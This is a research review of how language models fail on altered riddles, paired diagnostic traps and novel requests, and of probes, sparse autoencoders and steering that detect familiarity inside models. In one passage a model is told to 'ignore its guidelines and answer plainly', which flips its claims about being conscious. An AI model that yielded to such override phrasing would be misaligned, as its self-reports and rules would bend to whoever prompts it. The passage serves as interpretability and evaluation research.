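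One model's error on a variation of another riddle is harder to excuse. In the original, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. He should choose the lions, because they will have starved to death. In the variation, the lions have gone only three days without food. The model still chose them, and its explanation was that lions would be dead or too weak to attack after three days. If it had been correcting a supposed misquotation, it would have written about three years. Instead it used the new number and supported the old answer with a false claim about lions.

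The models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly. On the variations, o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%. A longer prompt that banned memorised solutions and unstated "standard" interpretations raised the accuracy of five smaller open models by 5 to 10 points. Some variations change only the numbers and leave the method the same, so errors on those could be calculation mistakes rather than memorised answers.

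The misquotation objection has least force when there is no famous original. People have asked whether to walk to a nearby shop countless times, but the car-wash question isn't a garbled version of any particular text. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares it with a control question about a coffee shop at various distances. For each distance, the researchers measured the log-odds of the answers:

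s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. For the coffee shop, the score falls along an S-shaped curve as the distance grows. If a model had accounted for the need to bring the car, its curve for the car wash would be flat and favour driving at every distance. All seven models instead produced a curve with much the same shape as the coffee shop's, but 2 to 10 units lower. Six still favoured walking at 100 metres in every phrasing. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving.

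The models therefore gave the car wash some weight, but only as one more consideration to balance against distance. The test required them to answer immediately, without reasoning step by step first. Its result is still more informative than a count of wrong answers, because it shows that the decisive detail had an effect, though one too weak to change the decision.

These results suggest that a minority of the errors occur because the model assumes the user misquoted a famous problem. Even when that assumption is sensible, silently acting on it is a poor choice, because some users mean exactly what they wrote. A model that suspects a mistake can answer the question as asked and add a sentence mentioning the famous version.

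### Whether extended reasoning removes the effect

Extended reasoning lets a model reread the question and catch its mistake, so it could plausibly remove the effect. The fairest tests compare the same model with and without it. It made little difference in RoR-Bench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 26.8% of the altered problems without it and 25.1% with it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 21.4% to 23.8%. On the unpuzzles, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did worse than the ordinary Flash model.

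Jang and colleagues examined what goes wrong during models' reasoning. They changed the solutions of 84 mathematics problems by adding conditions, and wrote 80 simplified logic puzzles. For the mathematics problems, another model checked whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response reflected the new condition. The researchers could then calculate accuracy over only the attempts in which the tested model had apparently understood the problem.

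On the problems adapted from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B correctly wrote down the new condition in 82% of attempts, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model from the same family. But when the models did write it down, QwQ solved the problem only 49% of the time, compared with 59% for Qwen2.5. The set contained just 34 problems and the margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. It is better evidence that a model can write down the decisive condition correctly and then fail to use it.

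The researchers also used embeddings to check whether each paragraph of a model's working was closer to the original problem's solution or the altered one's. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. In reasoning models, this share tended to grow as the working went on. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to catch an error, but also more chances to return to the method it knows.

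Some results point the other way. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, lost no accuracy on the 64 unpuzzles with reworded versions. In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, it solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed and missed only 3 that GPT-4o solved. But o3 and GPT-4o differ in more than their use of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much reasoning contributed.

All these reasoning models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are strong at ordinary puzzles. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a November test on 255 puzzles written by people, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1% at medium reasoning effort. GPT-6.1 Sol did best on wordplay, riddles and rhymes. But these puzzles came with hints and still contained their tricks, so always looking for a trick would lower a model's score only slightly.

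It remains an open question whether such models still miss altered riddles when they reason at length. A new test would need new pairs, because Unpuzzles and RoR-Bench have been public since 2025 and later models may have trained on the altered versions and learned those answers too. Similar training may also explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's good result, since other altered riddles were already circulating before its release.

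### One changed line in a patient's history

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) applied the paired design to diagnosis, where nobody would assume that a patient's history is a misquoted version of a more famous one. It used 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases.

In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen, and a relative has had a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. In the control case, he has had one himself, and the correct diagnosis is another pneumothorax. In the trap case, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg. Part of the clot can travel to the lung, so the correct diagnosis becomes pulmonary embolism. Everything else stays the same, including the misleading family history. The model diagnosed a pneumothorax both times.

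This resembles the supplier's refund more closely than any riddle does, because the decisive fact is one line in an otherwise ordinary record.

Chen and colleagues built the pairs in four steps:

1. From an existing collection of cases, they selected those in which the correct diagnosis and its main competitor had almost equal probabilities.
2. A language model turned each selected case into a patient's account in the first person.
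3. A language model replaced the details that distinguish the two diseases with details that point to the competitor, using the collection's own medical reference data.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results, and a pair stayed in only if at least two of them agreed that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis.

The main measure is the bias trap rate. Let xᵢᶜ and xᵢᵗ be the control and trap cases of pair i, yᵢ the correct diagnosis for the control, and f(x) the model's diagnosis. Then

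R = #{i : f(xᵢᶜ) = yᵢ and f(xᵢᵗ) = yᵢ} / #{i : f(xᵢᶜ) = yᵢ}

where # means "the number of". In words, it is the share of correctly diagnosed control cases for which the model repeats the same diagnosis on the trap. Leaving out the pairs with a wrong control diagnosis removes the most obvious cases of inability.

The rate was 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 51.9% for GPT-5, 46.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Out of 1,000 pairs, Gemini would diagnose about 536 control cases correctly. On the traps paired with those cases, it would repeat the old diagnosis 326 times, give the new one 110 times and name some other disease 100 times.

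Chen and colleagues argue that more capable models have stronger expectations and so fall into more traps. Their data support this only weakly. GPT-5 had a high trap rate, but it also got both cases right in 15.8% of pairs, more than any other single model. The researchers found no clear relationship between baseline accuracy and trap rate across the models.

They also sorted three models' errors by how each model treated the decisive evidence in its written reasoning. In "blindness", the model never mentions the evidence. In "underthinking", it mentions the evidence but gives the most likely diagnosis without testing it. In "overthinking", it invents an explanation that makes the evidence fit the wrong diagnosis, as with the starving lions. The reported figures for GPT-5 are 35%, 43% and 22%. They add up to 100%, so they are presumably shares of all its errors, which would mean that GPT-5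 mentioned the decisive evidence in about two thirds of the cases it got wrong.

To counter these errors, the researchers designed a system that makes the model list its observations before settling on a diagnosis. The system then searches for evidence that separates the candidate diagnoses and checks what each would lead a doctor to expect. Built on Qwen3-32B and given experience from up to 853 training cases, it reduced the trap rate from 43.5% to 33.8% and raised the share of pairs with both cases right from 11.9% to 24.2%. The system had access to medical databases and feedback from GPT-5 during training, so the improvement doesn't come from more careful reading alone.

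These results warrant caution. Even the best unaided model diagnosed only 54% of the control cases correctly, so the models were far from expert on ordinary versions of the task. The cases were already hard because they were selected to have two almost equally likely diagnoses. A high trap rate may also mean that a model tends to ignore any one-line edit, whether or not the rest of the case resembles something common in training. Paired edits that leave the diagnosis unchanged would not test for this, because a model that ignored them would be right to do so. A better control would be a one-line edit that reverses the diagnosis in a case with no strong stereotype.

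Language models also wrote the cases, and three of the judges were among the models tested. Mistakes the models share could have affected which pairs were kept. But four experienced physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% sound, so bad cases probably don't explain most of the errors.

The three judges, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also test subjects. For every trap, at least two of them had accepted the new diagnosis. But when they had to produce a diagnosis themselves, each gave the new one in fewer than a third of the traps whose control case it had got right. This is similar to how models could verify invented facts before they could state them. A model may see that the evidence supports an embolism when someone suggests it, but not think of it on its own.

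### How often models remark on the difference

Accuracy doesn't show whether a model noticed the change. A model could answer the cowboy question correctly by taking the days literally, without connecting it to any riddle. The clearest written sign of recognition would be a remark such as "this looks like the riddle about the horse, but the day is different".

The studies of altered puzzles count correct answers and traces of old solutions much more often than remarks that the puzzle has changed. Malek and colleagues mention that models sometimes gave the original solution without acknowledging the change, but they don't say how often. The prompt in *The Riddle Riddle* discourages such remarks by asking for one definitive answer and a single sentence of explanation. The figures from Jang and from Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring them, but they record whether a model mentioned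 the changed detail. A model can mention a blood clot in a patient's history without recognizing that it makes the case unusual.

*BrokenMath* (2025) tests models on mathematical statements that researchers altered to make them false. Its marking scheme separates solutions that point out the false statement and correct it, solutions that prove the original statement without mentioning the change, and solutions that detect no problem. Applied to the cowboy riddle, the same scheme could distinguish a model that detects the new day but still answers the famous version from one that does not detect the change.

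A model's remark that a question is tricky may not show that it has noticed the decisive detail. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), one sample answer calls the question about a car wash 50 metres away "trickier than it sounds", then recommends walking. The only reason it gives for driving is difficulty with walking, so it misses that the car has to be at the car wash.

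## Familiarity signals inside the model

A model computes its answer in many steps. Its answer to the car-wash question could be wrong even if an earlier step had produced a sign that the question was unusual. When developers publish a model's parameters, researchers can record these intermediate steps and look for a familiarity signal, a pattern that differs between things the model has encountered often and things it has not.

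A language model processes text in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. It represents each token as a list of a few thousand numbers, and each layer computes an update and adds it to those numbers. The numbers a model computes while processing text are called its activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. It multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results:

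s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Training sets the probe's weights and the constant b so that, for example, the score is high for well-known names and low for invented ones. If the probe also works on names outside its training set, the activations contain information that separates the two groups. This doesn't prove that the model uses that information, and the probe may be detecting something trivial, such as the length of the names.

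Steering tests whether a pattern affects behaviour. Researchers average the activations for known names and for unknown ones, subtract one average from the other to get a direction r, and add a multiple of it while the model is running:

h′ = h + αr

If a push towards "unknown" makes the model decline questions it normally answers, the direction can influence its answers.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network that learns to convert the model's activations into a much longer list, with nearly every entry zero, from which it can approximately rebuild them. Each entry, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable kind of content and has its own direction, which researchers can use to steer the model.

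### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders to look for familiarity features in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest, then searched for features that were active for one group but not the other.

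The best features worked for all four kinds of name. One responded to known names, such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another to unknown names, such as an invented player called Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature was also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, although some of those titles may have appeared in the data by coincidence.

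When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smallest model, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one case it led the model to invent a birth date for Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Later parts of the network normally retrieve facts about a name by attending to it, and the unknown-name feature also reduced this attention.

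The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it became a chatbot, yet their features influenced the chatbot's refusals. This suggests that chat training used an existing signal. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the signal may be specific to recalling facts and needn't imply any other kind of self-knowledge.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a "can't answer" circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default. A well-known name activates "known answer" features that suppress the circuit, so the model answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about an unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated these features artificially, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

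The circuit can also misfire without any intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses the default refusal, and the model makes up a plausible answer. In such a case, the features respond to the name, not to the fact the question asks for. The evidence comes from case studies of short prompts, and even on those the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

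At the shop, a signal like this could flag the wrong request. An ordinary customer may have a surname that did not appear in the model's training data, while the kettle maker may be a famous company whose name would be familiar to the model.

### Familiarity without the facts

Recognition and knowledge can be far apart, as Brzezinka (2026) shows in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a study of four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked the models to identify athletes, cities, writers and musicians in one sentence each. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka took the measurements at the last token of the question, before the model starts its answer.

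Instead of looking for a particular direction, Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread over the neurons, the individual units in a layer. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ², and the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

Dividing 1 by the inverse participation ratio (IPR) gives the effective number of active neurons. Four neurons with equal shares of the activity give an IPR of 0.25, so the effective number is four. If one neuron has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, the effective number is about 1.06. A second measure, the entropy of the same shares, rises as activity spreads out.

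The table shows the athlete results from whichever measure worked better. In the last two columns, a famous athlete counts only if all five of the model's sampled answers passed. Strict marking required each answer to be factually correct, while lenient marking allowed harmless omissions and answers that were cut off.

| Model size | Famous vs invented (AUROC) | Famous vs obscure (AUROC) | Obscure vs invented (AUROC) | Correct, strict (of 42) | Correct, lenient (of 42) |
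|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model's activations almost perfectly separated famous athletes from invented ones, but the model couldn't reliably describe any of the famous ones under the strict marking, and only larger models gave correct answers.

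The obscure names serve as an important control, because an invented name may produce unusual activations simply by being an odd string of letters. Obscure athletes have real Polish names, and the measures separated them from famous athletes just as well. If the signal reflected only familiarity, the measures should not separate obscure names from invented ones. In the larger models they did, so something about the invented names, or slight familiarity with the obscure ones, also contributes.

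The chance level for these scores is higher than usual because Brzezinka picked the best layer and measure after seeing the results and counted a separation in either direction. With randomly shuffled labels, the same procedure scored about 0.70 or higher one time in twenty, so the smallest model's 0.699 could be chance. The main result holds, because the scores stayed between 0.93 and 0.97 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half the names and tested it on the other half.

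The signal was much less useful for predicting whether an answer about a famous athlete would be correct. A probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but that model had only nine athletes in the "incorrect" group, and results for the other models were inconsistent.

### Graded familiarity and steering

Famous and invented names are easy to tell apart, so Brzezinka's *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) made the test harder by using 1,200 real Polish people and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, along with 240 invented ones. It tested twelve models from four families. Bielik and PLLuM were trained extensively on Polish text, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models.

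Probes separated real from invented names in every model family, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 for the largest model in each. A classifier that used only the spelling of the names reached 0.79, so spelling could account for much of the probes' performance, but not all of it.

In some model families, the score also rose with a name's popularity. Brzezinka measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.57 for the Bielik models and 0.28 to 0.36 for PLLuM, but at most 0.11 for Gemma 4 and Qwen3. In those last two families, the score indicated little beyond whether a name was real.

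Training on Polish text probably explains the difference. One PLLuM model was built by training Mistral NeMo further on Polish, which raised the correlation from 0.10 to 0.28. Another PLLuM model rose from 0.19 to 0.36 in the same way. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Bielik model scored far above the largest Qwen3. But page views are only a stand-in for exposure, because nobody counted how often the names occurred in the training data.

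Brzezinka used the athletes from the first study to test steering on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the only one that declined to answer questions. The steering direction was the average activation for famous names minus the average for obscure and invented ones. Pushing activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" cut refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model then wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. Steering in random directions at the same strength never caused a refusal and only garbled the text.

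This is strong evidence that the direction can control refusals in this model, but weaker evidence that it normally does, because Brzezinka added it at every token, including those of the answer. Each group also had just 42 athletes, and the same athletes were used to build the direction and test it. However, a direction built from some of the athletes separated the others about equally well, so it doesn't merely reflect quirks of the names used to build it.

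### Having a signal and acting on it

The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models never declined in 1,600 answers each, although a probe could identify the invented names from their activations. In the earlier study, the four Bielik models declined twice in 2,520 answers. Information about which names were invented was available before the first word of the answer, but these models had apparently not learned to decline in response.

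Gemma's refusals don't follow the signal closely either. It refused to answer more than half of the questions about real athletes, writers and musicians, but only 3% of those about cities. Its refusals therefore depend in large part on whether the question is about a person.

A developer could use the signal from outside the model by running a probe on each question and sending unfamiliar ones to a search tool. Brzezinka tried this and found that the probe was among the best methods that work before the model answers. On average, though, comparing five sampled answers for consistency predicted errors better than the probe did. That method requires the model to write five answers first, and a model that always pays the supplier would give five consistent answers.

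### Statements and documents

Researchers can easily invent new names, but it is harder to find whole statements that were certainly not in a model's training data. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of statement that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used made-up words, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

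Researchers showed 21 open models 100 statements of one kind, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. After fictional statements about cities, the typical model stopped accepting 27% of the true statements it had previously accepted. After made-up ones, it stopped accepting just over half. The unfamiliar material clearly affected the models' judgements, but it was no reason to doubt that Surat is in India, and such doubt is not evidence that the models registered which statements were new.

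Dies and colleagues also couldn't search the models' training data. They assumed that it included well-known fiction, and they wrote the other statements with made-up words chosen to avoid existing names. The models assigned higher probabilities to the fictional statements, which fits the assumption. But the two kinds of statements differ in meaning as well as familiarity, since a reader can picture an ocean but not the made-up "Jamoates."

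*Does This Look Familiar to You?* (Park, 2025) trained a classifier to separate documents familiar to a small Qwen3 model from unfamiliar ones, using the similarities between the model's activations at each layer and those at its last layer. The familiar documents covered well-known events, people and companies from before the model's release, and the unfamiliar ones covered new films, unusual events and scientific papers from after it. Park acknowledges that completely unlearned material is hard to identify, because new documents share people, background knowledge and patterns of events with old ones.

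Park tested the classifier mainly by an indirect method, further training on the passages it had labelled. Training on unfamiliar passages gave a reading-comprehension score of 78, compared with 63 for familiar passages and 71 for a random selection. The choice of passages made little difference on one set of medical questions, and training on the unfamiliar passages gave worse results on a set of news summaries. These results don't establish that the classifier correctly identified which passages the model had seen in training. The familiar and unfamiliar passages also differed in subject and date, a flaw that undermines many tests of membership inference.

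Little of the signal may remain when that flaw is removed. *Excess Separability* (2026) discusses a published test on two small models whose developers had deliberately added benchmark questions to the training data. The added and withheld questions came from the same benchmarks, so no method could tell them apart by subject or date. Every method, including a probe on the activations, scored within a few points of chance. This agrees with the twin experiment on OLMo 2, in which a single exposure left only a faint trace. Strong familiarity signals seem to require many exposures, like those a model gets to famous names.

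### Signals that don't depend on names

The feature that responded to "20 Angry Men" detected one changed detail in a familiar phrase. But a film title is a fixed string of words, so the model only needs to detect that the string is unfamiliar. The supplier's request contains no such unfamiliar string, because only a relation in it is new.

Some probes pick up signals that aren't tied to particular names. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) addressed a weakness of confidence scores, which also fall when many continuations are equally good. A model may be uncertain what follows "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it hasn't learned the answer, but it may be uncertain what follows "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable. The researchers checked whether a much larger model was confident about words on which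 a small model was uncertain. If it was, they counted the small model's uncertainty as a lack of knowledge.

A probe on the small model's activations predicted these cases with an AUROC of up to 0.94, while a threshold on the model's own uncertainty reached only 0.54. The test was easier because it left out intermediate cases. The words also tended to be dates, people and technical terms, so the test was again mostly about facts.

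Other probes predict whether the model will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on activations recorded just after the model processed a trivia question. The probes also worked on other tests of knowledge, and their scores correlated with how readily models replied "I don't know". However, a probe that predicts errors does not necessarily detect novelty.

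Whether a question is missing information depends more on its structure. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested probes for unanswerable questions on recent open models, including Qwen3.6-27B. On mathematical problems, the probes did far better than a classifier based on word counts. On questions about things nobody knows, the wording alone was enough to identify the unanswerable ones. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found that steering a model along a direction linked to unanswerability makes it abstain. But these signals concern whether a question has an answer, and the supplier's request has a clear one.

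Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a direction that separates questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, from questions that need recall, such as the capital of the United States. Steering along it improved results on both kinds. It would be useful to test where an altered riddle falls along this direction, because a model that treats the riddle as a recall question is likely to give the old answer. The direction doesn't measure familiarity, though, because it separates kinds of task, and simple arithmetic is as familiar to a model as any capital city. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) raises the question of whether the direction stays the same when the model is trained further.

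### Unfamiliar mathematics and altered logic

Hidden states on unfamiliar mathematics were the subject of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained two older models, Llama 2 7B and GPT2-XL, on simple arithmetic word problems. For each new problem, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the answer at every layer l and computed the Mahalanobis distance f(l) between this average and those for the training problems. The score measures how much the distance changes from layer to layer:

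S = (1/L) Σₗ |f(l) − f(l − 1)|

In Llama 2, activations for familiar and unfamiliar problems changed in similar ways up to about layer 20. After that, they settled for familiar problems but kept changing for unfamiliar ones. A score based on these changes detected unfamiliar problems better than earlier methods did.

But the unfamiliar problems came from other collections, some of them on geometry or number theory, so they differed from the familiar ones in wording and difficulty as well as structure. Wang and colleagues also counted a collection as unfamiliar if its problems were beyond the base model's ability, so a signal that tracked only difficulty would pass their test for novelty.

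*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) and *Confidence Without Cause* study cases closer to the altered puzzles. In the first, models judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and half the conclusions were wrong because of a single edit to the meaning. A probe trained only on other logical structures separated valid conclusions from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.96, even though the models' answers were unreliable. The gap between the models' scores for "yes" and "no" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887, which means much of the information was lost only when the model chose its answer. In *Confidence Without Cause*, the need to bring the car similarly shifted the scores on the car-wash question but seldom changed the answer.

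A model's activations can therefore encode the relation that decides the correct answer without that relation determining the model's answer. However, the probe in that study detects whether an argument is valid, which is different from whether it is familiar, since the model may have seen the same kind of invalid argument thousands of times.

*Confidence Without Cause* (November 2026) trained a probe to predict which of 135 families of physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for a simple measure of output uncertainty, and with so few families the difference could easily be due to chance. A probe for plain correctness did about as well, at 0.77, so the signal may reflect little more than how difficult a problem is for the model.

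None of these studies tests a probe on structural novelty itself, and we know of no other study that does. Such a test is difficult because changing a relation in a text changes its content as well as its novelty. A probe that separates suppliers' requests from customers' might only detect that the claimant is a supplier, which any competent model represents whether or not such claims are new to it.

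An experiment could settle this by giving the same text to models with different training. Researchers would train two copies of a model on nearly identical data, as in the OLMo 2 experiment. All refund requests would come from customers in the first copy's data and from suppliers in the second's. Both datasets would mention customers, suppliers and supply contracts equally often in other settings. A refund request from a supplier would then be new only to the first copy, and one from a customer would be new only to the second.

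The researchers would make many such pairs on different subjects. For each copy, they would train a probe on some of the pairs and test it on the rest. A probe that detects novelty should flag the supplier in the first copy and the customer in the second. Since every text would count once as new and once as old, any detector that used only the text would score 0.5 over the two copies together. To rule out difficulty as the explanation, they would also compare new cases with familiar ones, using only cases that the copy handles correctly.

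Steering would then test whether the signal affects behavior. If strengthening it made the first copy check the supply contract or pass the request to a person, the model could use the signal to respond to novelty. Failing to find a signal would be harder to interpret, because a linear probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. Training costs would probably limit the experiment to small models, and larger ones might develop a signal that small ones lack.

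## What models say when asked, and when they decline to answer

The shop's staff can't use a probe because they don't have access to the model's activations, but they could ask the model whether it has seen a case like this before. An answer of "no" is informative only if the model gives it more often for new cases than for old ones.

Three processes could produce the same sentence. The model might read an internal familiarity signal, like those that separate famous names from invented ones. It might infer novelty from the content, such as an odd name or a date after its training ended. Or it might repeat what people and chatbots tend to say about unusual requests. Inferring from the content can be quite reliable, but it wouldn't help with the supplier's message, which contains no strange name or date.

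Researchers could separate the three by changing one thing at a time. The table shows what should happen to the statement "I have not met this before" in each case, if the structure really is new.

| Change | Model reads a signal | Model infers from a name or date | Model repeats stock phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, but a model trained on many such cases | Statement disappears | No change | No change |
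| Odd name or late date replaced by an ordinary one | No change | Statement disappears | No change |
| Question reworded to suggest that the case is routine | No change | No change | Statement disappears |
| Activations steered towards "familiar" | Statement disappears | No change | No change |

Real statements may mix the three. Apparently nobody has run all four tests on statements about novelty, but there is related evidence on models' stated confidence and their statements about their own minds.

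### Where statements about oneself come from

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace models' stated confidence back to training text. They asked open models 4,817 factual questions and then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each question, they retrieved ten training documents that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the model's reply. The first set was about the subject of the question, and the second mostly discussed confidence in general terms.

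To estimate a document's influence, the researchers compared two gradients. A gradient ∇ℓ records how training on a text would adjust the model's parameters, here the ones that represent incoming words. For a training document d, a question q, an answer a, the request p and the stated confidence c, the influence is

ψ(d) = cos(∇ℓ(d), ∇ℓ(q, a, p, c))

The score is high if training on the document would move the parameters in the same direction as training on the exchange. Xia and colleagues then compared every content document with every confidence document for the same question and divided the content documents' wins by their losses. The last column below gives this ratio as a share of comparisons.

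| Model | Wins divided by losses | Comparisons won by content |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo 7B | 1.16 | 54% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.42 | 59% |

General talk of confidence influenced the largest of these models more than relevant content did, and it had nearly as much influence as relevant content in the other two. Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

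The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The search matched words, so it missed relevant documents with different wording. The ratios (0.75, 1.17 and 1.41) also hardly changed when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this as evidence that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the method measures influence on the whole exchange and is of little use for finding where the stated confidence came from.

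*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traces another kind of statement through training. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, the training collection that Merrill and colleagues searched. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later collection that contains some chatbot transcripts, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used to train a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to act as an assistant. The model adopted this way of speaking only after training on those dialogues.

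The finished model's descriptions of itself depended on how Šekrst prompted it. When asked whether it was conscious, it denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. When Šekrst removed the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the share of texts in which the model referred to itself as an AI fell from 34% to 5%.

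Šekrst argues that a model's report about its inner state is evidence about that state only if the report stays the same when the question is reframed and "I" refers to the model throughout. If developers trained the model to give the report by default, Šekrst also requires an internal state that changes the report when researchers manipulate it. Researchers have to identify that state without using the reports, because otherwise manipulating it might only strengthen the model's tendency to produce certain words.

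A report of novelty could fail in the same way. A model may write "this is an unusual situation" because its example dialogues contained many such polite remarks. Researchers could count these phrases in open training data, as Šekrst did with denials of consciousness. But novelty is easier to study than consciousness, because researchers can control what a model has seen and check whether its report is true. The models in the study had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so larger ones may give steadier reports. Šekrst cites an experiment by Lindsey (2025) that inserted the representation of a concept into the activations of much larger Claude models. Under favourable conditions, the models reported the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

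### Whether models can judge their own exposure

Researchers can test for a sense of novelty indirectly, by asking a model for a judgement that ought to depend on how often something appeared in its training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked two OLMo models which of two people, places, organisations, works of art or products was more popular. They turned the answers into a ranking and compared it with how often each name occurred in the models' 7.4 trillion tokens of training data.

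For the 32-billion-parameter model, the rank correlation was 0.795. But the researchers had chosen the 200 most frequent and the 200 least frequent names of each type from a sample of 5,000. A model that separated these two groups but ordered the names within each at random would already score 0.75. The correlation was 0.51 within the frequent group and only 0.31 within the rare group. The model's judgements therefore contain information about exposure, but they are much less reliable for distinguishing a rare name from a slightly less rare one.

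The study also can't show that the model's answers draw on a trace of how often each name appeared in its training data. Frequent names tend to belong to famous things, so a model could rate a city as popular based on the fact that it has ten million inhabitants.

*Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) removed such clues by inventing the facts. The researchers trained small models on fictitious people's diaries, which had one to eight separate entries each, and asked for all the entries by one person. The smallest models recalled a seemingly random number of entries. With enough parameters and training data, models of all three families tended to produce the right number, so they had some usable information about how many of that person's entries were in their training data.

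This ability may not extend to answering questions about exposure. The training data included the same request, with its answer, for 90% of the diarists, so the models had been trained on the task. A model could also recite entries until no further one seemed likely, without being able to state the total beforehand.

### Asking whether a question is new

The most direct recent test, *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026), took 40 research questions from conference papers that appeared after six frontier models were trained. Each model could search earlier papers, but not the one that answered the question. It then replied to a researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had already studied the question. In a separate session with the same search results, it had to answer yes or no.

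When asked whether the questions had been studied, GPT-6 Astra correctly said no for 98% of them, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it usually acknowledged that the question was open but described earlier work as having done most of it. The gap between the two rates was at least 30 percentage points in all six models. On a mixed set of studied and unstudied questions, the models' accuracy was between 89% and 99%, so they weren't simply answering "no" every time.

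The models hedged largely because some papers resembled the questions. For another set of open questions, Zyskind gave the models a fixed list of four papers and no search tool. Replacing the most similar paper with one that shared only the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%. Models also often described a paper as a near match when it differed from the question in several essential parts, but they rejected most of these claims when asked to check the paper separately. According to Zyskind, *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a model dismissed a new combination of ideas after finding its components in separate papers. The supplier's request is also a new combination of old parts.

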